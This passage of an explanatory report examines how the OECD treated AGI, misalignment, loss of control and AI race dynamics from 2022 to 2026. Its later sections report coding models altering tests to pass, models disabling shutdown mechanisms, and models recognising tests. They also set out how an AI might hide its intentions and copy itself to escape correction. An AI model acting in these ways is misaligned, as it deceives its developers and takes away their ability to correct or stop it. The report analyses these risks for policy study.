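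Another reply is that the workshop was only preliminary. The OECD called it "an initial scoping discussion" and promised to seek "broader input" in future. It was therefore open about the group's slant, and it did not present the conclusions as its own. This is a good defense against the charge that the OECD passed off a narrow group as representative. It is less convincing on agenda-setting, because people use a scoping discussion to decide what later meetings will cover.

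The OECD did keep its promise. The Expert Group on AI Futures first met in July 2023. Its 54 members came from at least 21 countries and included government officials and critics of the AI industry. The working party of government delegates had commented on the plans. Seven of the eleven outsiders from the workshop attended the first meeting. They were well placed but outnumbered by more than 40 other people from outside the OECD, one of whom was Holden Karnofsky, director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy.

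Governments had also begun to discuss the dangers of AI before the October workshop. The High Level Risk Forum brings together officials who prepare their countries for disasters. In June 2022 it and the foresight unit held a workshop on risks from AI and synthetic biology, with a tabletop exercise, according to the agenda in the OECD's *Emerging Critical Risks* (2023). The Secretariat later proposed a framework for managing "emerging critical risks", meaning new hazards or familiar ones in unfamiliar conditions. An official from the US Department of Homeland Security was to present the proposal, and a committee of governments would oversee the work. The forum's members eventually "welcomed" the framework as a "methodological tool", according to the OECD.

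The strongest version of the objection, that private donors brought AI risk to an organization whose governments had ignored it, is therefore wrong. The documents show that a private funder paid for work with the OECD on existential risk from AI, that Longview's adviser had a substantial role, and that no government delegate attended the October workshop. They do not show who chose the eleven participants, whether any government knew of the grant, or whether the money changed the text of any OECD publication. Answering that last question would require the drafts and the correspondence between Longview and the foresight unit, neither of which is public.

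## Artificial general intelligence: the expert group and its disagreements

The Expert Group on AI Futures gave the OECD a standing forum for the questions that the October 2022 workshop had raised. In its July 2023 concept note, the OECD asked the group to consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as the point where AI might surpass human intelligence "across a broad spectrum of activities". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing, while a system that outperformed good accountants and chemists at their jobs would come much closer. The definition does not specify how many activities make up a "broad spectrum" or whether they include physical work such as nursing.

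The note acknowledges that views differ on how likely AGI is and when it might arrive, but reports a "broad consensus among experts" in favor of planning for AGI and reducing its risks well before anyone develops it. It cites no survey to support this and does not identify the experts. The eleven outsiders at the 2022 workshop had agreed on something similar, but the OECD had described them as focused on long-term risks.

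The significance of the claim depends on what "planning" involves. Governments plan for asteroid strikes without expecting one soon, and few people would object to a similar effort for AGI. Reducing the risks well in advance is a bigger commitment because it takes money and attention away from other problems.

The group disagreed about this at its first meeting, on July 13, 2023. In its summary, the OECD listed three points on which comments differed: whether AGI is possible, what effects it might have (with existential risks as the example), and how much attention such long-term questions deserve compared with the effects of narrow AI. This is consistent with the concept note only if "consensus" is read in the weak sense of the asteroid example.

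The split is unsurprising given who took part. The participants included Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. They also included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now. The Chatham House Rule applied, so outsiders cannot know who took which side.

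One speaker wanted the group to narrow its disagreement over how likely existential risks are, because agreement would make policy easier. Members generally preferred to respect their differences rather than force a consensus, both in meetings and in publications. This made it hard to drop existential risk just because it was controversial, but also hard to get the whole group to endorse the concern.

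### From a member's idea to a policy paper

The group has three co-chairs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein is a German official who worked at the labor ministry in 2023 and had moved to the Federal Chancellery by mid-2024. The co-chairs and the Secretariat propose the topics for each meeting.

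The group grew from 54 members to more than 65 within a year. Its meetings usually lasted 90 minutes, which left less than a minute and a half per member, and several members complained that they could not all contribute properly. The group therefore did much of its work in writing, above all through a survey that the OECD began in August 2023.

The survey covered 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. The Secretariat had collected them from its own research, earlier events and the members' suggestions. According to the OECD, members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales. "Importance" combined the size of an effect with its probability. "Actionability" was how much difference a group of like-minded governments could make, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years.

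The importance scale put divisive risks at a disadvantage. If half the members gave human extinction a 10 and the other half, who thought it far-fetched, gave it a 2, its average would be 6. A familiar danger such as online fraud would rank higher if everyone gave it a 7. The OECD also calculated how widely the scores for each item varied, which a ranking by average alone would not show, and suggested that the most disputed items might be the best to debate. However, familiarity could also help the subject, since some members thought that "safety" had scored well in the early results because people found it easy to grasp.

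Low actionability scores also removed items. Hamish Hobbs, the Longview Philanthropy adviser in the Strategic Foresight Unit, used the early results to sketch good and bad futures, drawing on items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. A danger that everyone considered grave but beyond the power of governments would have been left out. Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant that a problem was difficult, not that it was unimportant, and the Secretariat agreed.

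Hobbs presented six undesirable futures, including poor governance of high-risk models, frequent misuse, and international competition that undermines safety. None of the six mentions AGI or a loss of human control, although poorly governed models could lead to such a loss.

By June 2024 the list of risks had shrunk from 43 to 38, and the list of policy options from 67 to 66. The Secretariat may have merged some items, but the published summaries do not explain the change. The Secretariat then drafted a report on the most important risks, benefits and policies, ten of each. The experts could comment on the draft before it went to AIGO, the working party of government delegates, for review.

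The OECD published the result, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, as a policy paper on November 14, 2024. The paper's top-ten lists include misaligned objectives, race dynamics and "red lines" for AI use. The abstract mentions the red lines but names only about half of the ten risks, omitting misaligned objectives and race dynamics.

AGI is less prominent in the OECD's public account of the paper. The OECD's blog post *AI's potential futures* mentions AGI once, among the benefits, in connection with a "speculative" tenfold increase in world output over decades. The post also describes the ten risks as "present today". That is a strange way to describe the main findings of a group the OECD had set up to study the future, but it probably made the list easier for policymakers to accept. The earlier drafts are not public, so outsiders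 cannot tell whether the survey, the Secretariat or the delegates most influenced the final selection.

### The argument of June 2024

The group met on June 25, 2024, to plan its second year, while the draft was still awaiting review. The meeting came right after two days of AIGO meetings, and government delegates were welcome to stay and take part. In its summary, the OECD described AGI as "a continuous theme throughout the session".

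Several members wanted the group to examine AGI in more depth. They asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027, as some AI experts and company leaders had predicted, and how governments could prepare. Some proposed a separate workstream to explore scenarios, including how to keep AGI in line with human preferences and how to reduce the risk that people would struggle to keep control of it.

This case does not depend on the early dates being right. Governments take years to prepare for a new technology, and even the OECD's non-binding AI Principles took eight months from the first expert meeting to adoption. If AGI has a fair chance of arriving within a few years, a government that waits for proof may have no time left to act.

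Others made a more modest case for covering AGI. They acknowledged that members disagreed about whether the concept was coherent, and that it had no agreed definition. But some companies had made AGI their stated mission and newspapers were writing about it, so policymakers needed someone to explain the sides of the debate.

Several opponents thought AGI already received too much attention, both from people who expected doom and from people who expected utopia. One was willing to discuss AGI but did not want it to dominate the group's work. This member thought people had perhaps overestimated generative AI at first, and that narrower systems could cause enormous problems without becoming AGI. The member also said that large technology companies often drove the discussion to secure more funding. Another participant wanted to start from the evidence and give priority to the risks with the best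 empirical support and the greatest impact.

The point about funding is a good reason to discount companies' predictions about their own products. It does not show that the predictions are false, and it does not apply to experts who have nothing to sell. The appeal to evidence is harder to answer, because a group that meets every six to eight weeks has to choose its subjects somehow. But evidence is most plentiful for harms that have already happened. If the group had chosen its subjects strictly by the available evidence, it would have studied the same problems as the OECD's other expert groups, and members generally agreed that it should leave present-day problems to them.

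Some suggestions fell between the two camps. One member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while old faults remain, such as a language model that writes brilliantly but still invents facts. Others wanted more attention to systems in which people and machines work together. The co-chairs and the Secretariat had suggested studying the members' disagreements, such as the one over "loss of control", to show policymakers both sides.

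They also suggested matching the type of publication to the subject. Formal OECD publications would suit areas where experts agreed and the full support of member governments was most useful, while blog posts and working papers could be used to publish exploratory ideas quickly. This is sensible, but it tends to put the most disputed subjects in the documents with the least official weight.

When a member asked for more work on national security, the Secretariat replied that defense was outside the OECD's remit, which limited what it could recommend.

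### What members said about loss of control in November 2024

The group met again on November 14, 2024, the day the policy paper came out. Yuko Harayama, who headed a support center in Tokyo for the Global Partnership on AI, presented three project proposals for 2025, on AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and methods for building safety into systems from the start. None of them was the AGI workstream that some members had asked for in June.

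The OECD's official summary mentions neither AGI nor loss of control. It records that Bengio presented a draft of his international report on AI safety and that, according to the draft, experts disagreed about some risks mainly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. Participants asked for clear procedures for handling disagreements within the group. One suggested publishing the range of opinions rather than seeking consensus.

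Daniel Faggella, who belongs to the group and runs the market research company Emerj, attended the meeting, and Emerj published a more revealing account. According to *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), participants disagreed about how likely and urgent the risks of AGI were. Some worried about losing human control of advanced systems, but "the majority were hesitant to prioritize this as a near-term focus". Emerj called the meeting a rare candid discussion of AGI at the OECD.

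This account is the clearest evidence of how much support the concern had in the group, but it comes from a single participant's company. It gives no count of opinions, and "the majority" may mean most of those who spoke. It is also imprecise in places, such as where the company wrote "cyber malfunctions" for the category of Bengio's that the OECD summary lists as "risk from malfunctions". Its main point is still consistent with the official record, since the members did not choose loss of control as a topic for 2025. A member could consider loss of control a serious danger for the 2030s and still hesitate to make it a near-term priority, preferring to begin with AI agents.

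### Scenarios and forecasts

The members agreed more easily on a method. They thought the group's advantage over other bodies was in using scenarios, detailed descriptions of possible futures that planners use to test policies. People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive can still work out together what a government should do if it does.

The group had already tried this on November 9, 2023, when it held an exercise based on the good and bad futures from the survey. According to the OECD, Schönstein said a year later that these scenarios had been "a key input" to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of global AI governance. The Global Strategy Group brings together senior officials from member governments, so the experts' work reached people well above the usual AI delegates. The reported remark does not show what the officials concluded or whether the scenarios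 led to any decision.

In June 2024 Rafał Kierzenkowski, the head of the Strategic Foresight Unit, described a second method, which was meant to quantify the disagreement. His unit was developing a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind, in which members of the expert group would estimate the probability of various future benefits and risks. The unit would then compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events who need not know much about AI. The OECD had not used the method before and treated the exercise as an experiment. Invitations were due to go out in July.

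Such an exercise could considerably clarify the dispute over AGI. The phrase "some experts are concerned" is compatible with almost any level of concern. If AI specialists put the chance of some disaster at 5 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.1 percent, policymakers could at least see the size of the gap and ask each side for its reasons. But these estimates would not settle the dispute, because forecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting unprecedented events.

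In November 2024 the members settled on two kinds of scenario for their future work, one on how AI's abilities might develop and the other on its effects on particular sectors such as health care or education. They began with abilities. According to the OECD (2025), the plan Schönstein presented in March 2025 had four scenarios, ranging from a plateau to "transformative advance". The group would assess the relative likelihood of each and its implications for policy.

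Several experts found this too narrow. They argued that the future depends on much more than ability, including how well systems are aligned with human values, how reliable they are, how much they act on their own, and whether a few companies control them. They doubted that one could draw lessons for policy without this context. Others replied that scenarios with too many factors are impossible to compare. The proposed compromise was to cover technical abilities first and other factors later.

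The compromise made the project manageable, but it also postponed the question that had divided the group. Whether people could still control an AI system that outperformed them depends largely on the factors left for later, not just on the system's ability.

Control did come up in the other half of the March meeting, which dealt with AI agents. An Anthropic employee demonstrated an AI model that could help congressional staff analyze bills and draft emails. Participants raised the problem of AI that disregards human instructions, and asked whether users or developers should be liable for what agents do. The OECD had approached autonomy in much the same way in 2019, as a question of who is to blame.

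### What the OECD published in 2026

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published on February 3, 2026, describes four scenarios: progress stalls at about the 2025 level, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. Members of the expert group had asked for an earlier end date than the original 2035 because AI might advance very quickly.

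Hobbs, now listed as a member of the Strategic Foresight Unit, drafted the paper. He and his co-authors interviewed nine technical experts, including Russell and Bengio, and the expert group reviewed the scenarios. Hobbs and his co-authors also thank nine government delegations for comments. Three of these delegations were from Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are outside the OECD but could take part because of the merger with the Global Partnership on AI. The paper is still a working paper, with less official standing than the 2024 policy paper, although it deals with AGI much more directly.

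The paper describes each future using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales for comparing AI with human abilities. The OECD developed them because it saw no systematic way to measure AI's abilities that policymakers could understand. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation and robotics. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale.

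If progress continues, Hobbs and colleagues expect that by 2030 AI could do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, while people set the general direction and limits. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on the seven mainly mental scales and 4 on the two physical ones. They add two variants that they call speculative. In the AGI variant, systems score 5 on all nine scales. In the superintelligence variant, systems exceed human level on the seven mainly mental scales and match it on the two physical ones.

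This gave the OECD a much more precise definition of AGI than the one in the concept note, and it partly answers the complaint of June 2024 that nobody had agreed on one, though the paper calls it only "one version". It is also stricter. A system that surpassed people at all intellectual work but was clumsy at manual tasks would probably count as AGI under the 2023 definition, but not under this one. A government that waited for AGI in the newer sense might therefore wait until long after the most important changes had happened.

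The paper's evidence also bears on the claim that early observers overrated generative AI. By 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and were outscoring human experts on a test of PhD-level science questions. Neither result shows that AGI is near, and according to the paper, systems still lagged in learning from experience and handling unfamiliar situations. But the abilities some people had dismissed as hype in 2024 were growing quickly. The analysis uses information only up to October 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

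The authors concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the scenarios or variants, including superintelligence by 2030. The interviewed experts mostly expected performance in line with slower or continued progress. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. All had low confidence in their predictions.

Publishing a paper that treats superintelligence within four years as plausible was a considerable step for an intergovernmental organization. But "plausible" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and these would justify very different policies. In March 2025 the group had planned to assess relative likelihood, and the year before, the Strategic Foresight Unit had set out to produce probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues assigned none because they considered the uncertainty too great.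 In their conclusions, they advise policymakers to consider the full range of possibilities.

The paper was closely linked to the *International AI Safety Report*. It thanks that report's writing team for its input, and a notice on the OECD's page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the scenarios as a contribution to the report's 2026 edition. Bengio chaired the report and was one of the nine interviewees. Agreement between the two publications about the future of AI should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

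The most extreme scenarios describe abilities rather than disasters. In the accelerated scenario, AI systems pursue "broad strategic goals that they can reflect upon and revise if circumstances change". Under the OECD's 2019 definition, people set the objectives. A system that revises its own goals might be very useful, or it might be the start of a loss of control, depending on whether people can overrule its revisions. The description of the scenario does not address whether they can.

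## Misalignment and loss of control in OECD publications

Speakers at OECD events had warned about AI systems with their own goals since spring 2023, but the OECD's terms for the problem kept changing. Its 2023 publications mention "power-seeking" and "collective disempowerment". In 2024 it wrote about humans "losing control" of artificial general intelligence, and later that year about "misaligned objectives". Of these, only misalignment is on its list of ten priority risks.

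### Stuart Russell's warnings in spring 2023

Stuart Russell gave a keynote speech at an OECD conference on AI and work in late March 2023, shortly before he became a co-chair of the futures group. *AI Foresight*, the OECD's summary of a later session at the conference, reports that he acknowledged AI's vast potential for good but cautioned against deploying machines worldwide that might have internal goals, when people do not understand how the machines work and cannot predict what they will be able to do.

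Russell's warning was more about ignorance than about hostile machines. The OECD paraphrased him as saying that the machines "may or may not" have goals. A developer that cannot tell whether its product has goals cannot check whether those goals match its instructions, and may discover a mismatch only when the product misbehaves.

Two days later, a panel at the same conference listed "the alignment problem" among the top risks of the next ten years, along with inequality and a development race. The OECD defined it as AI actions that do not align with "intended goals and preferences". Hamish Hobbs, the Longview adviser, and Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind called for new frameworks to deal with the growing autonomy of AI systems. The OECD's summary of the session has no named author and no disclaimer, and does not mention loss of control. Session summaries are the lowest rank of OECD document,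 although this one attributes opinions to named speakers.

Russell was also one of three co-chairs of an online roundtable on May 31, which the OECD held after the G7 asked it to work on generative AI. Fourteen other experts attended. The Chatham House Rule applied, so none of the opinions in the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* can be traced to him. The participants mainly discussed how to release powerful models, measure their quality and anticipate their effects on jobs.

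The written contributions to the roundtable came closer to discussing control. One suggestion was that regulators should make developers test their systems for "dangerous capabilities and alignment", because general-purpose models might acquire such capabilities "inadvertently or by default". Another was that regulators should not let "AI 'panic'" replace an open and flexible approach.

### "Power-seeking" and "disempowerment" in 2023

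*Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023), the first paper in the OECD's series on artificial intelligence, came out that September. Its abstract covers jobs, copyright, bias and disinformation but none of the longer-term dangers. In its online summary of the paper, the OECD also mentioned "potential long-term challenges in controlling machine actions". It referred to safety research on "emergent behaviours", meaning behaviors that developers did not foresee, such as greater agency and "power-seeking tendencies", and acknowledged that the subject was "fiercely debated".

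Power-seeking here means that a system acquires money, computer access or influence because these help with almost any task. The OECD used "collective disempowerment" more loosely, for a process that can "slowly erode human decision-making power", whether because systems take power or because people hand it over for convenience. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 excludes the second, passive case from its definition of loss of control, so the OECD's phrase was broader than the term that later became standard.

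The OECD made the argument most briefly on an undated web page about generative AI. It wrote that over the longer term, systems might seek power or pursue "hidden sub-goals to achieve a core objective". It said this behavior "might not align with human values and intent" and could lead to "systemic harms and collective disempowerment". A hidden sub-goal is an intermediate goal that a system pursues without its users knowing. For instance, an AI assistant told to finish a report on time might secretly copy a colleague's password to get the data faster.

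These sentences come near the end of the page, after sections on false answers, copyright, jobs and energy use. The page has no named author or disclaimer. A visitor could easily take it for the OECD's settled opinion, although nothing on it shows that any government approved the wording.

### "Losing control" in 2024

The OECD's first substantial discussion of misalignment and loss of control was in the 2024 edition of its *Digital Economy Outlook*, a flagship report on digital policy. The key findings of the AI chapter, *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), include the view of "some experts" that difficulty in aligning machine outputs with human preferences "could result in humans losing control of AGI". The OECD immediately added that people dispute whether AGI is plausible, and that others consider the topic a distraction from near-term risks.

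The body of the chapter has a passage on "demystifying" the debate about control and alignment. It describes reward hacking as one sign of misalignment. The OECD's example is a social media system that promotes extreme articles because they keep people engaged, although those people might prefer more balanced ones. The passage then describes how a system could develop sub-goals that differ dramatically from what its developers wanted, and might even resist being switched off. Some experts also feared that highly capable systems could develop too fast for people to keep control, for example if machines learned to improve themselves.

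The OECD also cited an opposing argument by the AI scientist Yann LeCun that AGI may be exceedingly hard to achieve, which would make worries about misalignment premature. It noted that the research had few peer-reviewed articles and no standard terminology.

The chapter reports that respondents to the expert group's 2023 survey disagreed about loss of control, which some put among the most important risks of AI and others among the least important. The respondents agreed much more about the lack of robust methods to align AI outputs with human values, which they ranked among the most important future risks.

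The members may have had different dangers in mind when they rated misalignment, which could explain why these results seem to conflict. Loss of control is the most serious possible result of poor alignment, but others include biased decisions and addictive news feeds. An expert who was thinking of those could rate misalignment highly and still regard loss of control as fantasy.

The chapter does not give the scores or identify which assumptions divided the respondents. Members had asked for something more thorough in September 2023, when some proposed the "Oxford Process", in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of it. The OECD noted the idea and promised to show members its drafts so they could check whether it described their debates fairly.

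### "Misaligned objectives" in the November 2024 paper

The November 2024 policy paper, which drew on the survey, does not include loss of control among its ten priority risks. The closest item is misalignment, which is worded differently in two OECD publications. An OECD blog post about the paper calls it "misaligned objectives" and explains that it is difficult to specify an AI system's objectives so that they fully match human intent and values. The post adds that, as systems become more autonomous and embedded in society, this could lead to harmful decisions, "including possible catastrophic consequences". A disclaimer at the end limits these views to the post's authors and not the OECD or its member countries.

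The other version is in *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which has a higher status because the Digital Policy Committee approved it for publication on December 13, 2024. Its summary of ten risks lists "unexpected harms" that arise because people lack adequate ways to align a system's objectives with what those affected want and value. This item does not include the word "catastrophic", which may have been left out only to save space, since the summary gives each risk a single phrase. Even so, the blog's wording is not a reliable guide to what governments agreed to publish.

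The survey result probably explains why the list includes misalignment but not loss of control, since the scoring disadvantaged divisive risks. The Secretariat or government delegates could also have preferred the milder item, but the list can be explained without assuming this.

The OECD mainly proposed research as a remedy for misalignment. One of its ten policy priorities is to invest in AI safety, including alignment, methods for explaining AI decisions, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Others cover risk management, liability and banned uses. None of the ten deals specifically with keeping the ability to shut a system down.

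### Papers on capabilities and agents in 2026

The OECD next came close to the subject in two working papers published in February 2026. The 2030 scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues included systems that could revise their own strategic goals. Their paper carries a notice that it should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD or its member countries, and that working papers describe preliminary results or research in progress. None of the nine capability scales behind the scenarios measures whether a system accepts correction, so a system could reach the highest level on all of them whether it was obedient or uncontrollable.

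Ten days later, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a working paper on AI agents. The argument about control applies most directly to agents, because they carry out tasks on their own. But the paper's stated purpose is to compare definitions of agents and provide data on their use, and its abstract does not mention misalignment or loss of control.

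It relates agents to the OECD's definition of an AI system, which had changed since 2019. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the new one covers "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective may be one that a system has learned from its training data without anyone writing it down, so the new definition could accommodate misalignment.

The phrase "loss of control" had meanwhile become more common elsewhere. By November 2025, according to Apollo Research, it appeared in a California law, a US Senate bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and some companies' safety policies.

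### From misalignment to loss of control

OECD publications contain all the parts of the argument that misalignment could lead to loss of control, but the OECD has rarely put them together. The argument starts from the claim that objectives are hard to specify. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell expressed this claim mathematically in *Consequences of misaligned AI* (2020). They compared the designer of an AI system to a principal in economics, someone who hires an agent whose interests differ from their own. The research institute Stanford HAI (2024) restated their proof in simple terms.

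Suppose a hospital cares about waiting times, recovery rates and patients' dignity. Dignity is hard to measure, so the hospital tells an AI system to maximize a proxy based only on waiting times and recovery rates. If all three depend on the same staff and money, the system can keep improving the proxy by taking resources away from dignity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under mild assumptions, enough optimization of such a proxy eventually produces results that are arbitrarily bad by the standard of the true goal. This can happen even if the system is not malicious.

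One objection is that modern language models learn from vast amounts of human writing rather than working from a short formula, and they usually infer what people leave unsaid. For example, a traveler who asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight does not have to add that the ticket must not be stolen.

But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. In 2025, researchers found that some coding models passed tests by changing the tests or the scoring program instead of solving the problem. When asked, a model could often explain that its user would not have wanted this. These results support the claim about objectives, although the cheating that researchers found was often easy to spot and did little damage.

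Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the system does produce value, at least in theory, if a person regularly revises the proxy as conditions change. If patients complained, for example, the hospital's managers could add dignity to the instructions. A badly specified goal is therefore much less dangerous as long as people can keep correcting it, and the rest of the argument is about whether they can.

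The next claim in the argument is that capable systems will act with growing autonomy. A company can require human approval for every payment or change to its software, however capable the system is, but approval takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use an agent. During 2025, companies increasingly sold agents that browse the web and write and run code with little supervision. The OECD blog post *What agentic AI is and does* described agents as "becoming more autonomous" and as a possible driving force behind productivity. This claim is the best-supported part of the argument because it requires only that people respond to ordinary commercial incentives.

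The next claim is that some sub-goals serve almost any objective. A system told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps it fetch coffee, even if it has no survival instinct. Similarly, training may favor behavior that gets around human restrictions if those restrictions lower the score that training rewards.

Skeptics answer that a system will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve the system's goal. They argue that developers can train a system to accept shutdown, and that a system handling one short task at a time would gain little from planning for its own survival. In the 2024 *Outlook*, the OECD added that such scenarios were thought to require AGI, which was hypothetical.

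Later evidence weakens the OECD's point. In laboratory tests in 2025, some language models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of problems, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. None of these models met the OECD's 2026 definition of AGI, so a system can evidently interfere with being switched off without matching people at everything.

These tests do not show that the models wanted to survive. The researchers set up a conflict between finishing a task and accepting shutdown, and small changes in the instructions greatly altered how often the models interfered. A model may have given priority to the wrong instruction. For an operator, however, the practical problem is the same whether a system resists shutdown because it wants to survive or because it gives too much weight to finishing its task.

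The last claim, that correction may then fail, is the most doubtful because people have many ways to regain control. They can cut off a system's access to the internet, shut down its servers or use other AI systems to monitor it. Small failures should also give developers a chance to fix problems before large ones happen. For correction to fail, a system would have to overcome several of these defenses, perhaps by hiding its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere.

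The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. It also found that models could more often tell a test from real use. A system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would deprive developers of early warnings. AI has advanced since the report, so its assessment of abilities may be out of date, but no publicly known incident meets its definition of loss of control.

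In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research advised governments to focus on conditions outside the model, such as where people deploy a system and what they permit it to do, because there is limited understanding of how systems' abilities and tendencies contribute to the risk of losing control. Governments can follow this advice without deciding whether machines have goals.

The structure of the argument helps to explain why the OECD's experts disagreed so sharply. Loss of control by this route requires all four claims to hold. An expert who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, would put the overall chance at about 41 percent, while one who gives each a 40 percent chance would put it below 3 percent. Experts who differ moderately on each claim can therefore disagree about whether loss of control is a leading danger or a remote one.

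### The hiring tool

The OECD illustrates misaligned objectives with an AI system that reviews résumés and learns to repeat the discrimination in past hiring data. The employer wants the best candidates, but the system learns to find people who resemble those the company hired before. The two goals overlap enough for the tool to seem useful, but the difference between them harms the kinds of people the company used to reject.

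The example suits an economic organization because labor ministries already know about discrimination in hiring, and many countries have laws against it. An official can understand misalignment from it without accepting that AGI is possible. It also shows that nobody has to intend the harm, which people often miss when they imagine dangerous AI as a villain.

It may also bring together people who worry about present harms and those who worry about future ones. According to Stanford HAI, Hadfield-Menell argued that the mathematical case for taking AI safety seriously is also a case for involving more people in AI development. Designers are likely to omit what matters to people they have not consulted. Rejected applicants could have told the employer what its tool was missing, and patients could have told the hospital that dignity mattered to them.

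But the hiring tool illustrates only the claim that objectives are hard to specify. It ranks résumés and does not make plans, so sub-goals such as avoiding shutdown would not help it. The employer can also switch it off. On Apollo Research's scale, this case would be at most a "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control.

The example also leaves unclear whose values a system should follow. The tool may faithfully reproduce its employer's past preferences, and some employers would be content with the result. The conflict is then between the employer and the applicants, and a court can settle it. When control is lost, the system acts against its own operator. Discrimination law, audits and better training data address the first problem well but do little about the second.

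As a result, the OECD's explanation goes from a biased résumé filter to "possible catastrophic consequences" with only a brief mention of greater autonomy in between. A skeptical official could dismiss the phrase as exaggeration or take it to mean discrimination on a very large scale. Neither reading would lead the official to ask whether a ministry could still stop an AI agent it had put in charge of a payment system.

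The OECD could have kept the hiring tool and added a second example, such as an agent told to keep a website running that blocks an engineer from taking it offline. This would have introduced resistance to correction without requiring anyone to believe in superintelligence. Governments would probably have accepted it, since they had already added a clause on overriding and safely decommissioning AI systems to the OECD AI Principles in May 2024.

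## Race dynamics: competition as a source of danger

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing companies or countries to put speed before safety. A developer that knows how to test whether people can still correct an AI system may skip the test because a rival is about to release its own system. Of the ideas about extreme risk that reached the OECD, this one probably needed the least explaining to economists, because it describes a collective-action problem and does not require machines with their own goals or unusually reckless developers. Overfishing works the same way. Each crew earns more by catching more fish, but if every crew does so, the fish run out and they all lose.

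In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, but a disaster is more likely if the winner takes fewer of them. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger. So can information about rivals' progress, since a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to skip precautions.

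In the two-player model of *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), each player can either wait until it understands the technology better or build immediately. A player that builds chooses between a more capable version and a safer one. Choosing capability improves a player's odds of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

### A worked example

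Two developers are enough to illustrate the basic logic. Suppose each can be either careful or hasty. The payoffs are invented numbers that combine a developer's profits with its share of any harm.

| Developer A | Developer B | Payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs if haste costs 2.5 in expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Hasty | Careful | 5, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| Careful | Hasty | 1, 5 | 1, 2.5 |
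| Hasty | Hasty | 2, 2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets a payoff of 3 for being careful and 5 for hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore hurry and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that becomes careful while its rival hurries drops from 2 to 1.

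Now suppose the law makes any hasty developer liable for the harm it may cause, at an expected cost of 2.5. If B is careful, A gets 2.5 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets −0.5 from haste and 1 from care. Care is now better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Both developers therefore choose care and get 3 each, without incurring the liability.

In this example, any charge above 2 would keep both developers from hurrying. With a charge of 1.5, haste would still be the better reply to a careful rival, so one developer would hurry while the other held back. The developer must also be able to pay. A 5 percent chance of owing 50 is an expected cost of 2.5, but a company worth only 10 would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, so its expected cost would be only 0.5 and haste would again be the better choice. No company could pay for mass deaths, so liability is a better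 remedy for expensive failures than for catastrophic ones.

A richer model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition does not always produce a race. Two companies decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now, or to test it and release it later. An early release risks liability but wins a larger share of the market. Suppose that testing is perfectly reliable and that a company releasing early and alone loses 4 on average at first (the numbers are again invented). Both companies release early if the head start is worth 5 later, but both wait if it is worth only 1.

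If the head start is worth 3, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Neither would release early alone, because it would bear the full initial loss of 4. But if both release early, they split that loss, and each loses only 2, less than the head start is worth. Both may therefore release early out of what Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out", although both would have earned more by waiting.

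The model can also produce the opposite problem. When testing is unreliable and the two systems are likely to have the same faults, each company may wait for the other to go first and discover them.

Choi and colleagues also found that making companies pay for all the harm they cause can make them wait too long, because a company ignores the benefits that go to its customers. If it keeps a third of the total benefit, it should pay for about a third of the harm.

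### From a conference session to a policy paper

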